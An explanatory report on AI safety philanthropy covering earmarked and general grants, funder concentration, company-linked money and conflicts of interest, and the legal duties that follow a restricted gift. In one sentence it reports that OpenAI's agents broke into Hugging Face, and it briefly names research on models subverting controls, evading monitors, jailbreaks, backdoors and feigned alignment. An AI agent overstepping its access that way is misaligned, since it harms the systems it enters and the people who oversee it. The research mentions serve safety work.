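# Earmarked funding for AI safety, and conflicts of interest when the money comes from the companies being overseen

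## Who pays for AI safety work and how gifts are restricted

AI safety is the research, testing and policy work that aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Charities, university groups, small companies, government institutes and the AI developers themselves all do some of it. Philanthropists pay for much of the work outside the developers, and many restrict their gifts to one purpose, such as a benchmark, a fellowship or research on a single topic. Whoever holds the money must then spend it as promised. This has become more delicate because a good deal of the money now comes from people who grew rich, or expect to, on shares in the companies that the recipients test, study or criticise.

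### The basic terms

A restricted (or earmarked) gift may be spent only on a purpose the donor has named, while general support may be spent on anything within the recipient's charitable purposes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, has received both from Open Philanthropy, for years the largest grantmaker in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's grants list shows $4,132,488 in general support for 2025 and a separate $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. If the improvements had cost only $50,000, Epoch would have needed Open Philanthropy's permission to spend the other $20,000 on rent.

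One page of that list, from around February 2025, has 25 grants. Only three have "general support" in their titles, and they account for about $8.7 million of the $27.9 million in stated amounts. Titles are a rough guide to how grants are restricted, since the binding terms are in the grant agreement, and a gift to a university for AI safety more or less has to name a purpose.

The label "general support" can also mislead, because the same grant can be restricted for the charity that receives it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds on behalf of wealthy donors, describes nearly all its grants as general support, but the money often goes to a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for somebody else's project. AI Impacts, a research project, gets its grant through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and six projects in the 2026 round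 got theirs through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Such a grant is general support for the project's staff, but it is a restricted gift to the sponsor, which may spend the money only on that project.

An intermediary receives money from funders and chooses or administers the grants. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs giving plans for rich donors and runs its own funds. A donor who pays into its Frontier AI Fund restricts the gift to a field but lets Longview choose the recipients.

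An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models or reviews a developer's safety claims, and an overseen company is the developer whose models or claims are examined. A developer also counts as overseen when a funded think tank studies its conduct or a funded newsroom reports on it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced an eight-week agreement that gives the nonprofit METR access to its employees and internal transcripts, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. In this case, METR is the evaluator and Anthropic is the overseen company.

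A person has a conflict of interest when a second interest could sway a judgement they owe to others. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and led its AI grantmaking, and he sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported. Open Philanthropy also granted OpenAI $30 million. Karnofsky owed OpenAI his loyalty as a director, but as a grantmaker he also owed his donors an unbiased view of which groups, including OpenAI's critics, deserved money. This was a conflict of interest even if he never made a wrong decision because of it.

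### From a few private donors to AI company shares

In its early years the field depended on a few private donors, some of whom were also investors. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* recounts that Peter Thiel, the lead donor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind after the institute's founder introduced him to DeepMind's founders. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy, which drew on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, started an AI programme in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023. Cryptocurrency money briefly looked set to rival it. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the exchange FTX put more than $530 million into over 70 AI companies, laboratories, think tanks and researchers, according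 to a tally in The Seattle Times' *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s crypto empire has disrupted AI*, though at least $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic rather than a gift. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and grantees worried that courts would claw their money back. The Anthropic stake later sold for $884 million, which helped repay FTX's customers. The next source of money was Anthropic's own staff. In February 2026 the company began letting current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq, the first developer of frontier models (the most capable ones) to do so. It sold shares at $83, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion, and they closed the day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven founders' holdings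 were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### The main funders

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff find and investigate grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, pays for most of them. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years, so the 2026 total overstates what grantees will spend that year. For example, Epoch's latest renewal is $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research,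 a technical safety laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two. (The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives a figure for Redwood that appears to cover about one year.) Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

For the other funders, the most convenient source is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author warns that many of the figures are best guesses. The table uses its figures except where a funder has published better ones.

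| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Its own figures for commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | 2026 extrapolated from half a year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35M | $63.6M | 2026 is its own figure, main round only, all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M | about $100M | 2026 from a job advertisement |
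| Schmidt Sciences | about $10M | about $20M | 2026 is an estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | A guess from announced grants and plans |

Some of these figures are rough estimates. The bulletin's estimate for Longview is double the increase in the total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at year-end to $266 million in June. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026. SFF's figure is more certain, but it includes longevity research and other work unrelated to AI. It is also more than double the top of SFF's own forecast of $14 million to $28 million for the round, which is a reason to treat forecasts in this field with caution.

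The table omits two sources of money because the bulletin does not cover them. One is public funding, spent by government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Private funders' early choices can shape what that money later supports. Coefficient paid for work on Cybench and LAB-Bench, tests of hacking and biology skills that national institutes have adopted. It also supported Redwood's early research on containing models that try to subvert their controls, a line of work the UK institute now also pursues.

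Companies' own grant programmes have so far been small by comparison. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program offered 20 to 50 research grants of up to $50,000 each (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*), for a total of at most $2.5 million. That may be changing, as the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study the effect of AI on workers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Both programmes restrict the money to economics, so neither pays anyone to test Anthropic's models.

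### How much of the money is Coefficient Giving's

Estimates of Coefficient's AI safety funding in 2025 differ. The bulletin's figures for that year, including small funders, add up to about $550 million, of which it attributes $400 million (72%) to Coefficient. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. The difference probably comes from definitions, since the bulletin counts public grants from two funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general, while Coefficient's description of its total does not mention policy work. Using Coefficient's figure lowers its share only to about 70%.

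A different calculation gives a much lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate at $9 billion to $15 billion, about 20 times what it estimates AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies a field of $450 million to $750 million, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The share is unlikely to have doubled in a year. More likely, the "20 times" is a loose ratio and covers a wider field than the $168 million does. If the top of that range is right, though, the bulletin misses many donors, and 70% is too high. Against the same range, the 2025 figure of $351 million would be 47% to 78%. The public numbers allow only a rough estimate that Coefficient gave between half and three-quarters of the philanthropic money in 2025. Its share of all funding, including from governments and companies,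 must be lower.

In the 2026 forecasts, the share drops to around 55% even as the dollars roughly triple. That drop depends almost entirely on the two guesses for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. It also makes funding look more varied than it is, because separate funders can get money from the same donor. The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn has long been SFF's main funder, but Moskovitz is listed with him on most of the grants in its 2026 main round. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that plans four rounds a year, also starts with money from both men.

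In the October 2025 post, Coefficient's staff acknowledged that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and that other donors could correct their blind spots. For example, they had been slow to act on the view that better models raised the return on technical safety research, and were glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of it in the meantime. They also wanted more donors because Good Ventures declines some grants they consider outstanding and is a poor fit for some conservative policy groups. A policy group's funders affect how others receive its work, so a right-leaning group gains from recognisably right-leaning donors. Many of the strongest grantees also want only a minority of their income from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about another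 dollar.

The post also claims that outside donors can expect opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. This is Coefficient's own estimate, and the post invites donors of $250,000 a year or more to take Coefficient's advice. A donor who follows that advice brings new money and gives the grantee a second funder to list in its accounts, but the grant still rests on Coefficient's judgement alone. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* makes the same objection about Anthropic's staff, although Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

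There is a decent case for one large funder. Coefficient has around 70 people on AI safety by the bulletin's count, far more than anyone else, and it can move fast: it approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. The drawback of this speed is that a few staff members' views have a lot of influence, since a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her organisation money because it serves Anthropic's interests. But in SFF's 2026 round, where independent assessors make the recommendations, $480,000 of Moskovitz's money went to PauseAI Global, a separate body with the same broad aim. One grant can't settle whether Elmore is right, but it does suggest that who selects the grants can matter as much as whose money it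 is.

New donors may make funding less concentrated, but not immediately. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and does not expect his organisation to be overwhelmingly dominant. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report on KSL.

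### Four kinds of company-linked money

Company-linked money is money from an overseen company, a fund it owns or that owns it, or its founders, staff or investors. It reaches recipients in four ways, which differ in who picks the recipient and how easily an outsider can see the link.

Some of the money comes directly from AI companies. Examples include the Economic Futures grants and Anthropic's gifts of $50 million to the city of San Francisco and $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs political candidates who favour AI safety rules. Payment in kind also counts. METR refuses money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them for its tests. This is sensible for an evaluator, but it still means that the companies cover one of METR's costs.

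Some AI safety funding comes from a fund with an ownership tie to the AI company being overseen. The two large examples are the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic has dedicated 5% of its shares. Such a fund may have charitable purposes of its own, but the amount it can give away rises and falls with the company's share price.

Founders, staff and investors give as individuals. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, and many of its 5,300 employees are prospective donors. Employee gifts can also include company money, because Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one that a long-serving employee gives. The employee picks the charity, and the company supplies up to three-quarters of the gift.

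Money can also pass through an intermediary such as Coefficient, Longview or a donor-advised fund. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which legally owns the money while the donor recommends grants from it. The recipient deals with the intermediary and may never learn whose shares paid for the grant.

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard that last route is to trace. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help finance Good Ventures and Coefficient, which support METR, which reviews Anthropic. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, replied that the shares were held entirely by "our foundation" and that he did not benefit personally. Berger replied that they did not go to Coefficient. Forbes put the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have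 been worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Good Ventures' latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but groups private holdings without naming them, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a given grant began as Facebook or Anthropic stock. Moskovitz's reply addresses the suspicion that he profits personally, but a foundation that holds the shares can still give more when Anthropic does well.

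Read literally, the definition covers most of the field. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic, so every grant they finance to a group that studies Anthropic is company-linked, even if all the money came from Facebook. The main reason to keep the four kinds apart is to avoid treating such a grant like a payment from Anthropic itself.

Sorting by the source of the money also doesn't show which way an interest might bias the work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds it (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient's main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. If that interest swayed anyone, it would have been towards a harsher report on OpenAI.

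## Choosing how narrowly to earmark a gift

Redwood Research receives money from Coefficient Giving on two sets of terms. Some of it is general operating support, according to Coefficient Giving's 2025 advertisement for technical AI safety staff. Good Ventures also lists $1.1 million for Redwood's collaborations with outside researchers, on projects related to a 2025 call for proposals.

The terms a donor picks determine who decides what counts as AI safety and how much anyone can check afterwards. The table lists the terms from loosest to tightest.

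| Instrument | Who decides what counts as AI safety | What the donor can check | What the recipient loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support | The recipient's managers | Accounts and overall output, but not what one gift bought | Little, though funders may expect it to stay on course |
| Cause-wide fund | The fund's managers | The fund's grants, if it publishes them | The right to spend on other causes |
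| Call for proposals | The staff who write the list of topics | Whether each grant fits a topic | Time spent applying, and ideas that fit no topic |
| Project grant | Donor and recipient, in the grant agreement | Spending against budget, and whether the work appeared | Freedom to drop a weak project, and often some overhead |
| Prize | The judges | The winning entry | Pay while doing the work |
| Computing or model access | The provider | How much the recipient used | Any chance to spend the gift on salaries or rent |

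The order is only rough. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered general support to existing research nonprofits, so a funder can select grantees strictly and still let them decide how to use the money. Prize winners can also usually spend the money as they like, however strict the judges were about the entry.

### From general support to free computing

General support lets the recipient define safety, so the donor must do most of its checking beforehand. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, set a higher bar for general support than for project grants because Coefficient considered broader requests harder to assess. It expected applicants' plans to stay close to work they had already done well, and advised groups with very different plans to seek project grants. A group that hopes for renewal therefore has a reason to keep doing similar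 work, even though the terms don't require it.

How much a donor to a cause-wide fund can check depends on what the fund publishes. Manifund, a platform on which individual "regrantors" pick the projects, makes everything public, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin also reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had not posted a payout report in a long time.

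A call for proposals limits funding to listed topics and sometimes excludes certain work. For example, Coefficient's 2026 call on AI and global health, worth $10 million to $30 million, excludes building new AI tools for particular health outcomes, according to Arizona State University's notice to its researchers, *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Calls are common in AI safety, and the AI Safety Fund and the UK-led Alignment Project both use them.

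A project grant specifies the work to be done, but people can still disagree about whether that work is AI safety. Open Philanthropy ran a narrow call for benchmarks that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Under that call, Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing agents themselves, and so advancing what AI can do. The grants may still have been good, since people who build agents are well placed to test them. But a donor who checked only that Princeton delivered the benchmark would have missed the dispute.

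Prizes suit work that judges can assess quickly. For example, Open Philanthropy made six grants totalling $20,000 to winning teams in the AI safety category of a hackathon. The donor takes hardly any risk because it pays for finished entries, and the losing teams are paid nothing. That is acceptable for a hackathon, but few researchers could afford to risk going unpaid for a two-year study.

Gifts in kind restrict the recipient most. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* offer up to six months of access to the company's models, with technical support and scheduled check-ins. The company judges proposals on criteria such as relevance to model safety and, for tests, whether they measure the intended ability. Such access may be worth more to a researcher than cash if no one else can supply it. But it also lets the company choose who studies its models, and the researcher still needs another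 source of funding for salaries.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research

The most detailed public example of a listed-topic call is Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research. It covered 21 areas and had a budget of about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and those who then submitted a full proposal could expect a decision in about two months.

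Open Philanthropy put a star on eight of the areas to show it was especially eager to fund them, and a dagger on three to warn applicants of a high bar.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Can an attacker make a model break its safety rules? |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | When do models pretend to share their trainers' aims? |
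| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | What do a model's internal activations represent? |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | How likely is a rare but disastrous output? |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | What could align a system far cleverer than people? |

Half of the starred areas were about attacking a model or its safeguards. One was control evaluations, which test whether monitoring and restrictions would hold if the AI tried to get around them. Others dealt with jailbreaks, planted backdoors and replacements for adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave.

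Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew and wasn't a ranking of the most important research. One person's knowledge could have a large effect, and a different hire might well have produced a different list. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) describes spending most of his time on getting better proposals, partly by writing calls for them. A colleague commenting on the post credits him with contributions to the sections on theory and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and thinks the grants in both fields would have been fewer and less useful without him. Model transparency had more areas than any other cluster, though only one star.

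This bias is defensible because a funder who can't tell a strong proposal from a weak one will waste money even on an important topic, and the technical team still had only three grantmakers in late 2025. But another commenter on Mendel's post argued that most of Coefficient's grantmakers didn't understand the hardest parts of alignment, and so rarely funded work that people who did understand them thought promising. If that's right, the bias is worse than a gap in coverage, because the staff wouldn't know which proposals they were misjudging.

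The daggers, which marked topics held to a higher bar, are harder to defend. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would stay reliable for AI well beyond human level. Yet it put daggers on new approaches to aligning superintelligence and on conceptual work on the risks. Speculative proposals are hard to assess, so a small team may have been right to ration its time this way, but it meant that a researcher with a new approach to the hardest problem in the call faced a higher bar than one studying jailbreaks.

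The call listed the research it was meant to fund, but it is less clear what it did fund. Besides Redwood's $1.1 million, it funded two projects led by Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, according to a university notice reposted by Granted AI. The whole technical team made $40 million of grants in 2024, and the call alone was meant to match that within five months. By late 2025 Mendel expected the team to pass $140 million for the year, but that figure includes renewals for whole organisations, so it doesn't show how much went through the call. Good Ventures' entry for the Redwood grant doesn't name any of the 21 areas, so an outsider can confirm that the money went to a project under the call, but not whether the favoured areas got more of it.

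Later calls may depend less on what senior staff know. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes trainee placements that include drafting a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance, after reviewing the literature and interviewing outsiders. That would bring in more views, though the mentor still decides which outsiders' views end up in the text.

### The Challenge Fund

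The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, gives recipients less freedom. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad for research on four security challenges, according to the institute's *Grants* page. Applicants may also propose other topics within its remit. The fund requires additionality, meaning that the research would not happen without the money, but this is hard to check.

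Shortlisted applicants typically spend two weeks revising the proposal with a research sponsor, who is a member of the institute's staff. The institute decides within four weeks of the full application. It then pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and holds regular progress meetings. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance.

| | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Challenge Fund |
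|---|---|---|
| Grant size | Typically $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Topics | 21 areas, others possible | Four challenges, others possible |
| Help with the proposal | Written guide, then talks with staff | A research sponsor for each shortlisted applicant |
| Main condition for payment | Legal checks beforehand | Milestone reports, monthly in arrears |

Both funders shape the research before they pay for it. Mendel says a researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing, and after several conversations he gave the researcher and a colleague $1 million to attempt something far more ambitious. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. The funders differ more after the award, when the institute can stop paying within a month or so if a project stalls.

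That control can strain a small group's finances. A one-year project on the maximum grant spends nearly £17,000 a month before the institute repays it. A university can easily cover that, but a new nonprofit with three staff may not be able to. The institute may be right to accept this drawback, because it has to account for public money. A private donor who copied the terms would exclude small groups without having that reason.

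### The case for narrow earmarks

The most obvious argument for a narrow earmark is accountability. A donor that pays for a benchmark can ask to see it, while one that gives general support has to rely on an annual report and judge the organisation as a whole. This check is limited because a recipient that would have built the benchmark anyway can spend the money it would have used on something else.

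Neglected topics are a stronger argument for earmarking narrowly. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post by a Coefficient staff member, lists work for which the organisation had not received good applications, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. General support for existing groups would fill these gaps only if the groups chose to do this work. Coefficient now often designs the project itself and looks for a founder to run it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, and Coefficient closed its call for AI governance applications partly to free staff for it, which left researchers with their own ideas one fewer way to apply.

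A donor may also know things that the recipient or another funder doesn't. In an early grant competition run by another organisation, Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of them won grants. Open Philanthropy had the impression that none of the ten would have advanced without him, though it was unsure of its overall effect on the competition. The episode shows that an expert can change which work gets money, but not whether the four projects were better than the ones they displaced. A donor who relies on its own expertise should be able to answer that question.

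### The case for general support

Researchers usually know more about their work than the people who fund it, and they learn sooner when an approach has failed. A restricted gift makes them spend time persuading the donor of what they already know. Coefficient Giving seems to accept this for groups it trusts. It wants its strongest grantees to have room to pursue their own top priorities, and has encouraged them to ask for larger budgets for computing and salaries.

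Topics also become outdated quickly. Open Philanthropy expected its 2025 priorities to change, and by the end of that year its technical team wanted enough staff to update and reopen the call for proposals periodically. A funder can rewrite a call in a few weeks, but it can change a two-year grant agreement only if the grantee agrees.

Overhead is the share of rent, accounting and management that no single project causes. Open Philanthropy's call limited it to 10% of direct costs, and Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* has the same limit. Suppose a laboratory's overhead is actually 25% of direct costs. A $1 million grant under a 10% limit pays for about $909,000 of research and $91,000 of overhead. The laboratory has to find another $136,000, most likely from its general support, so a donor who insists on paying only for research relies on other donors to give with fewer restrictions.

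Funders can fix this without giving up the earmark. Some universities waive overhead on philanthropic gifts, and Open Philanthropy was willing to send money through their gift offices. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* list includes a $461,069 grant to Training for Good for both a European technology policy fellowship and its operating costs.

The two sides disagree most about how much checking a donor needs to do. A commenter on the Coefficient post, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pointed out that the fund's temporary assessors look at groups for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. They rely on the common-sense view that a group seems good and needs money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. The Coefficient staff member replied that some well-regarded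 groups still have funding gaps because they want other donors, or because the next dollar would do less good there than elsewhere. He also had private information that counted against some of the fund's choices. Both could be right, because quick checks may be enough to identify a sound organisation but reveal little about what its next $10 million would achieve.

Results can't easily settle the dispute. Funders tend to give general support to organisations with a good record and project grants to the rest, as Coefficient openly did in its governance call. If groups with general support later do better, the cause may be their freedom in spending the money or the record that got them the support. A fair test would compare similar groups that got the same amount on different terms, and follow them long enough to see some projects fail.

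Until someone runs such a test, a donor's choice should depend mainly on what the donor knows. A donor with no technical staff gains little from naming a method, and would do better to back a proven group or a fund that publishes its grants. A donor who has found a real gap, and can judge the people offering to fill it, has a good reason to fund that project alone. For a first grant to an unfamiliar group, Coefficient's governance team preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider more once it had seen results. The drawback of waiting to loosen the terms is that new groups often change their plans most in the first two years.

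### When a $1 million method is overtaken

Suppose a donor gives a laboratory $1 million for two years of work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers use these small networks to break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and hope that people can recognise what each one means. In 2025 Open Philanthropy called them the most widely studied way to find features, and wanted researchers to try others. The laboratory spends $500,000 in the first year, and then another method proves much better.

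Under the earmark, the second $500,000 must still go to sparse autoencoders unless the donor agrees to a change or the law allows one. If each dollar spent on them now buys a fifth as much useful knowledge as a dollar spent on the new method, the second $500,000 is worth only $100,000, and the whole gift is worth $600,000. If the donor had given $1 million for AI safety in general, the laboratory could have switched methods and got the full $1 million in value.

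This leaves out the donor's reason for choosing a method, which is the belief that it works better than what the laboratory would have chosen. To make up the lost $400,000, the donor's method would have to achieve 80% more per dollar in the first year than the laboratory's own plan, and few donors can claim that. But a donor has to decide before anyone knows whether the method will last. If there is a 30% chance that a better one arrives after a year, the method needs an advantage of about 14% for the two gifts to be equal on average. If the chance is 50%, it needs about 27%.

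The cause-wide grant also achieves its full value only if the laboratory switches methods. Researchers who have spent a year on a method have code and half-finished papers they may not want to abandon. If they spent half of the second year's money on the old method, the cause-wide gift would be worth $800,000, which is still more than $600,000 but less than the donor hoped for.

A donor can avoid most of the loss by earmarking the gift for a problem instead of a method. Open Philanthropy did this in its call when it asked for ways to find the features a model represents, and a laboratory with such a grant could switch methods without asking anyone. The donor could also hold back the second $500,000 until a review after twelve months, as Foresight may do by making later payments on long or expensive projects depend on progress. That protects the donor's money, but the laboratory then can't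 safely promise a new researcher more than a year's work.

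## Writing the restriction and the legal duties that follow

A laboratory that wants to drop an outdated method first has to know whether its donor's preference is legally binding, which can depend on a few words in a letter. In the US, most of the rules are in state law. Every state except Pennsylvania has enacted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a 2006 model statute on how charities hold, invest and spend donated funds. England and Wales rely on trust law and the Charities Acts of 2011 and 2022.

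### What makes a restriction binding

Under UPMIFA, a restriction has to be in the gift instrument. The Iowa Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* defines a gift instrument as a record under which a charity receives or holds the money, including the charity's solicitations. A signed agreement, a will or a trust deed clearly qualifies, and a fundraising page can too. If an evaluator's website asks for money to test models for bioweapons risks, the evaluator can't spend what it raises there on a policy conference.

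Spoken wishes count for much less. UPMIFA's spending rules are based on written documents and don't require a charity to rely on what a donor said aloud, according to the official comment printed in the Colorado Code (2022). The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Perfecting Donor Intent* (2018) adds that the written directive must accompany the gift. A letter that arrives a year later is normally too late, because the charity already owns the money free of any condition.

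The wording of the restriction also has to impose a duty. In an English case from 1884, a man left his property to his wife "in full confidence" that she would do right by their children, and the Court of Appeal held that she was free to do as she liked with it. A donor who uses similar wording to say that a laboratory will concentrate on alignment risks leaving the laboratory free to spend the money on other work.

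English charities call money with a binding purpose a restricted fund, and spending it on anything else is a breach of trust. Some American courts treat a restricted gift to a charitable corporation as a trust, while others treat it more like a contract, which can affect who may sue. In both countries, money that a board sets aside on its own initiative isn't restricted. If a laboratory announces that it has reserved $2 million for interpretability from its general support, its board can later reverse that decision.

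### A sample clause

The clause below would suit the $1 million gift for work on sparse autoencoders. It restricts the gift to the problem that the method was meant to solve, rather than to the method itself. A lawyer would have to adapt it to local law and the donor's tax position.

> (1) The Charity shall spend the Gift of $1,000,000, and any interest on it, only on research into how to find and interpret what AI models represent internally. This includes salaries, computing, and overhead of up to 25% of direct costs. The Charity may choose and change the methods. (2) The Charity shall not spend the Gift on training a model that anyone intends to sell, or on work for which an AI developer is already paying. (3) If the Charity's board concludes that this research has become impossible, or much less useful for reducing the risks of AI than other research the Charity could do, it may spend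 the rest of the Gift on other technical research into preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. The board shall record its reasons and give the Donor 60 days' notice, but does not need the Donor's consent. (4) By 31 March each year, the Charity shall send the Donor a statement of what it spent on salaries, computing and overhead, and a list of the work it finished or abandoned. The Donor has no right to see findings before publication. (5) The Charity shall pay anything left on 31 December 2029 to [a second charity] for the purpose in clause 1 or, if that has failed, in clause 3. Nothing returns to the Donor. (6) The Donor may agree to changes in writing and may enforce these terms in court. When the Donor dies, [a named person or body] takes over both powers, and nobody else inherits them.

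The exclusions depend on facts that an accountant or a contracts manager could look up. A ban on "capabilities research" would be closer to what many donors want, but the dispute over Princeton's benchmark grant shows that informed people can easily disagree about which work advances capabilities.

Clause 3 gives the board a lot of discretion, but it should be lawful, because a charity that uses a fallback is following the terms of the gift. The text published by the West Virginia Legislature confirms that a charity can use a power in the gift instrument to change a restriction without following the statute's own procedure. The risk is that a board short of money for something else may decide that the original purpose has become less useful. A donor who worries about this could require consent instead of notice, or name an outside researcher to decide. Both changes would make the fallback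 slower, and requiring consent would make it useless if the donor stopped responding.

Clause 5 sends leftover money to another charity because a US donor who claims a tax deduction has to give up the gift permanently. The donor can lose the deduction if there is a serious chance of getting the money back. Private foundations and government funders don't have this problem, and often ask for unspent money back.

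Donors often use much shorter wording, and it can fail in several ways.

| Wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "We hope this will support alignment research" | It only expresses a hope, so the charity may spend the money on anything within its purposes |
| "For AI safety" | It binds, but covers so much that a donor could rarely prove a breach |
| "For research on sparse autoencoders" | The laboratory has to keep using the method until the donor or a court agrees to a change |
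| "For Dr Lee's project" | When Dr Lee leaves, nobody can tell what the donor wanted |
| "Not for capabilities research" | Donor and researchers may disagree about what this includes |
| "Unspent money returns to the donor" | It can cost a US donor the tax deduction |

A restriction that says only "for AI safety" is too broad only if the donor wanted something narrower. According to the National Center for Family Philanthropy, donors often name a project that exists on the day of the gift, and when the project ends, the gift document doesn't show what they wanted it to achieve.

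### The duties of directors and trustees

Once a charity accepts a restricted gift, its board owes duties that American lawyers usually call obedience, loyalty and care. Obedience means spending the money on the stated purpose even if the board can think of a better one. A summary of UPMIFA published by the Maine Legislature tells charities to give primary consideration to the donor's intent "as expressed in a gift instrument". A board that believes control research is more urgent than interpretability can refuse a gift for interpretability, ask for different terms or use a fallback clause, but it can't accept the money and quietly spend it on control research.

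The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the charity's interests ahead of their own. A director who works for an overseen company must tell the board about that job before it votes on a grant to test the company's models. A director nominated by the donor has the same duty of loyalty to the charity. That director must follow the written restriction but owes the donor nothing more, and should ignore a phone call from the donor asking for a friendlier research agenda.

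The duty of care requires board members to act as an ordinarily prudent person would in a similar position. For a restricted gift, most of this work comes before signing, when the board should check that the charity can do the research for the money offered and that someone will keep track of when reports are due. If the charity holds shares in an AI company, the duty also covers deciding whether to sell them.

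A charity must also be able to show how much of each restricted gift is left. This requires separate records, though not always a separate bank account. If a laboratory with $400,000 of its own receives $1 million for interpretability and spends $200,000 of the gift on that work, it should have at least $800,000 left. If its bank balance is $700,000 and it has no other liquid assets, it has spent at least $100,000 of the gift on something else, even if it meant to put the money back.

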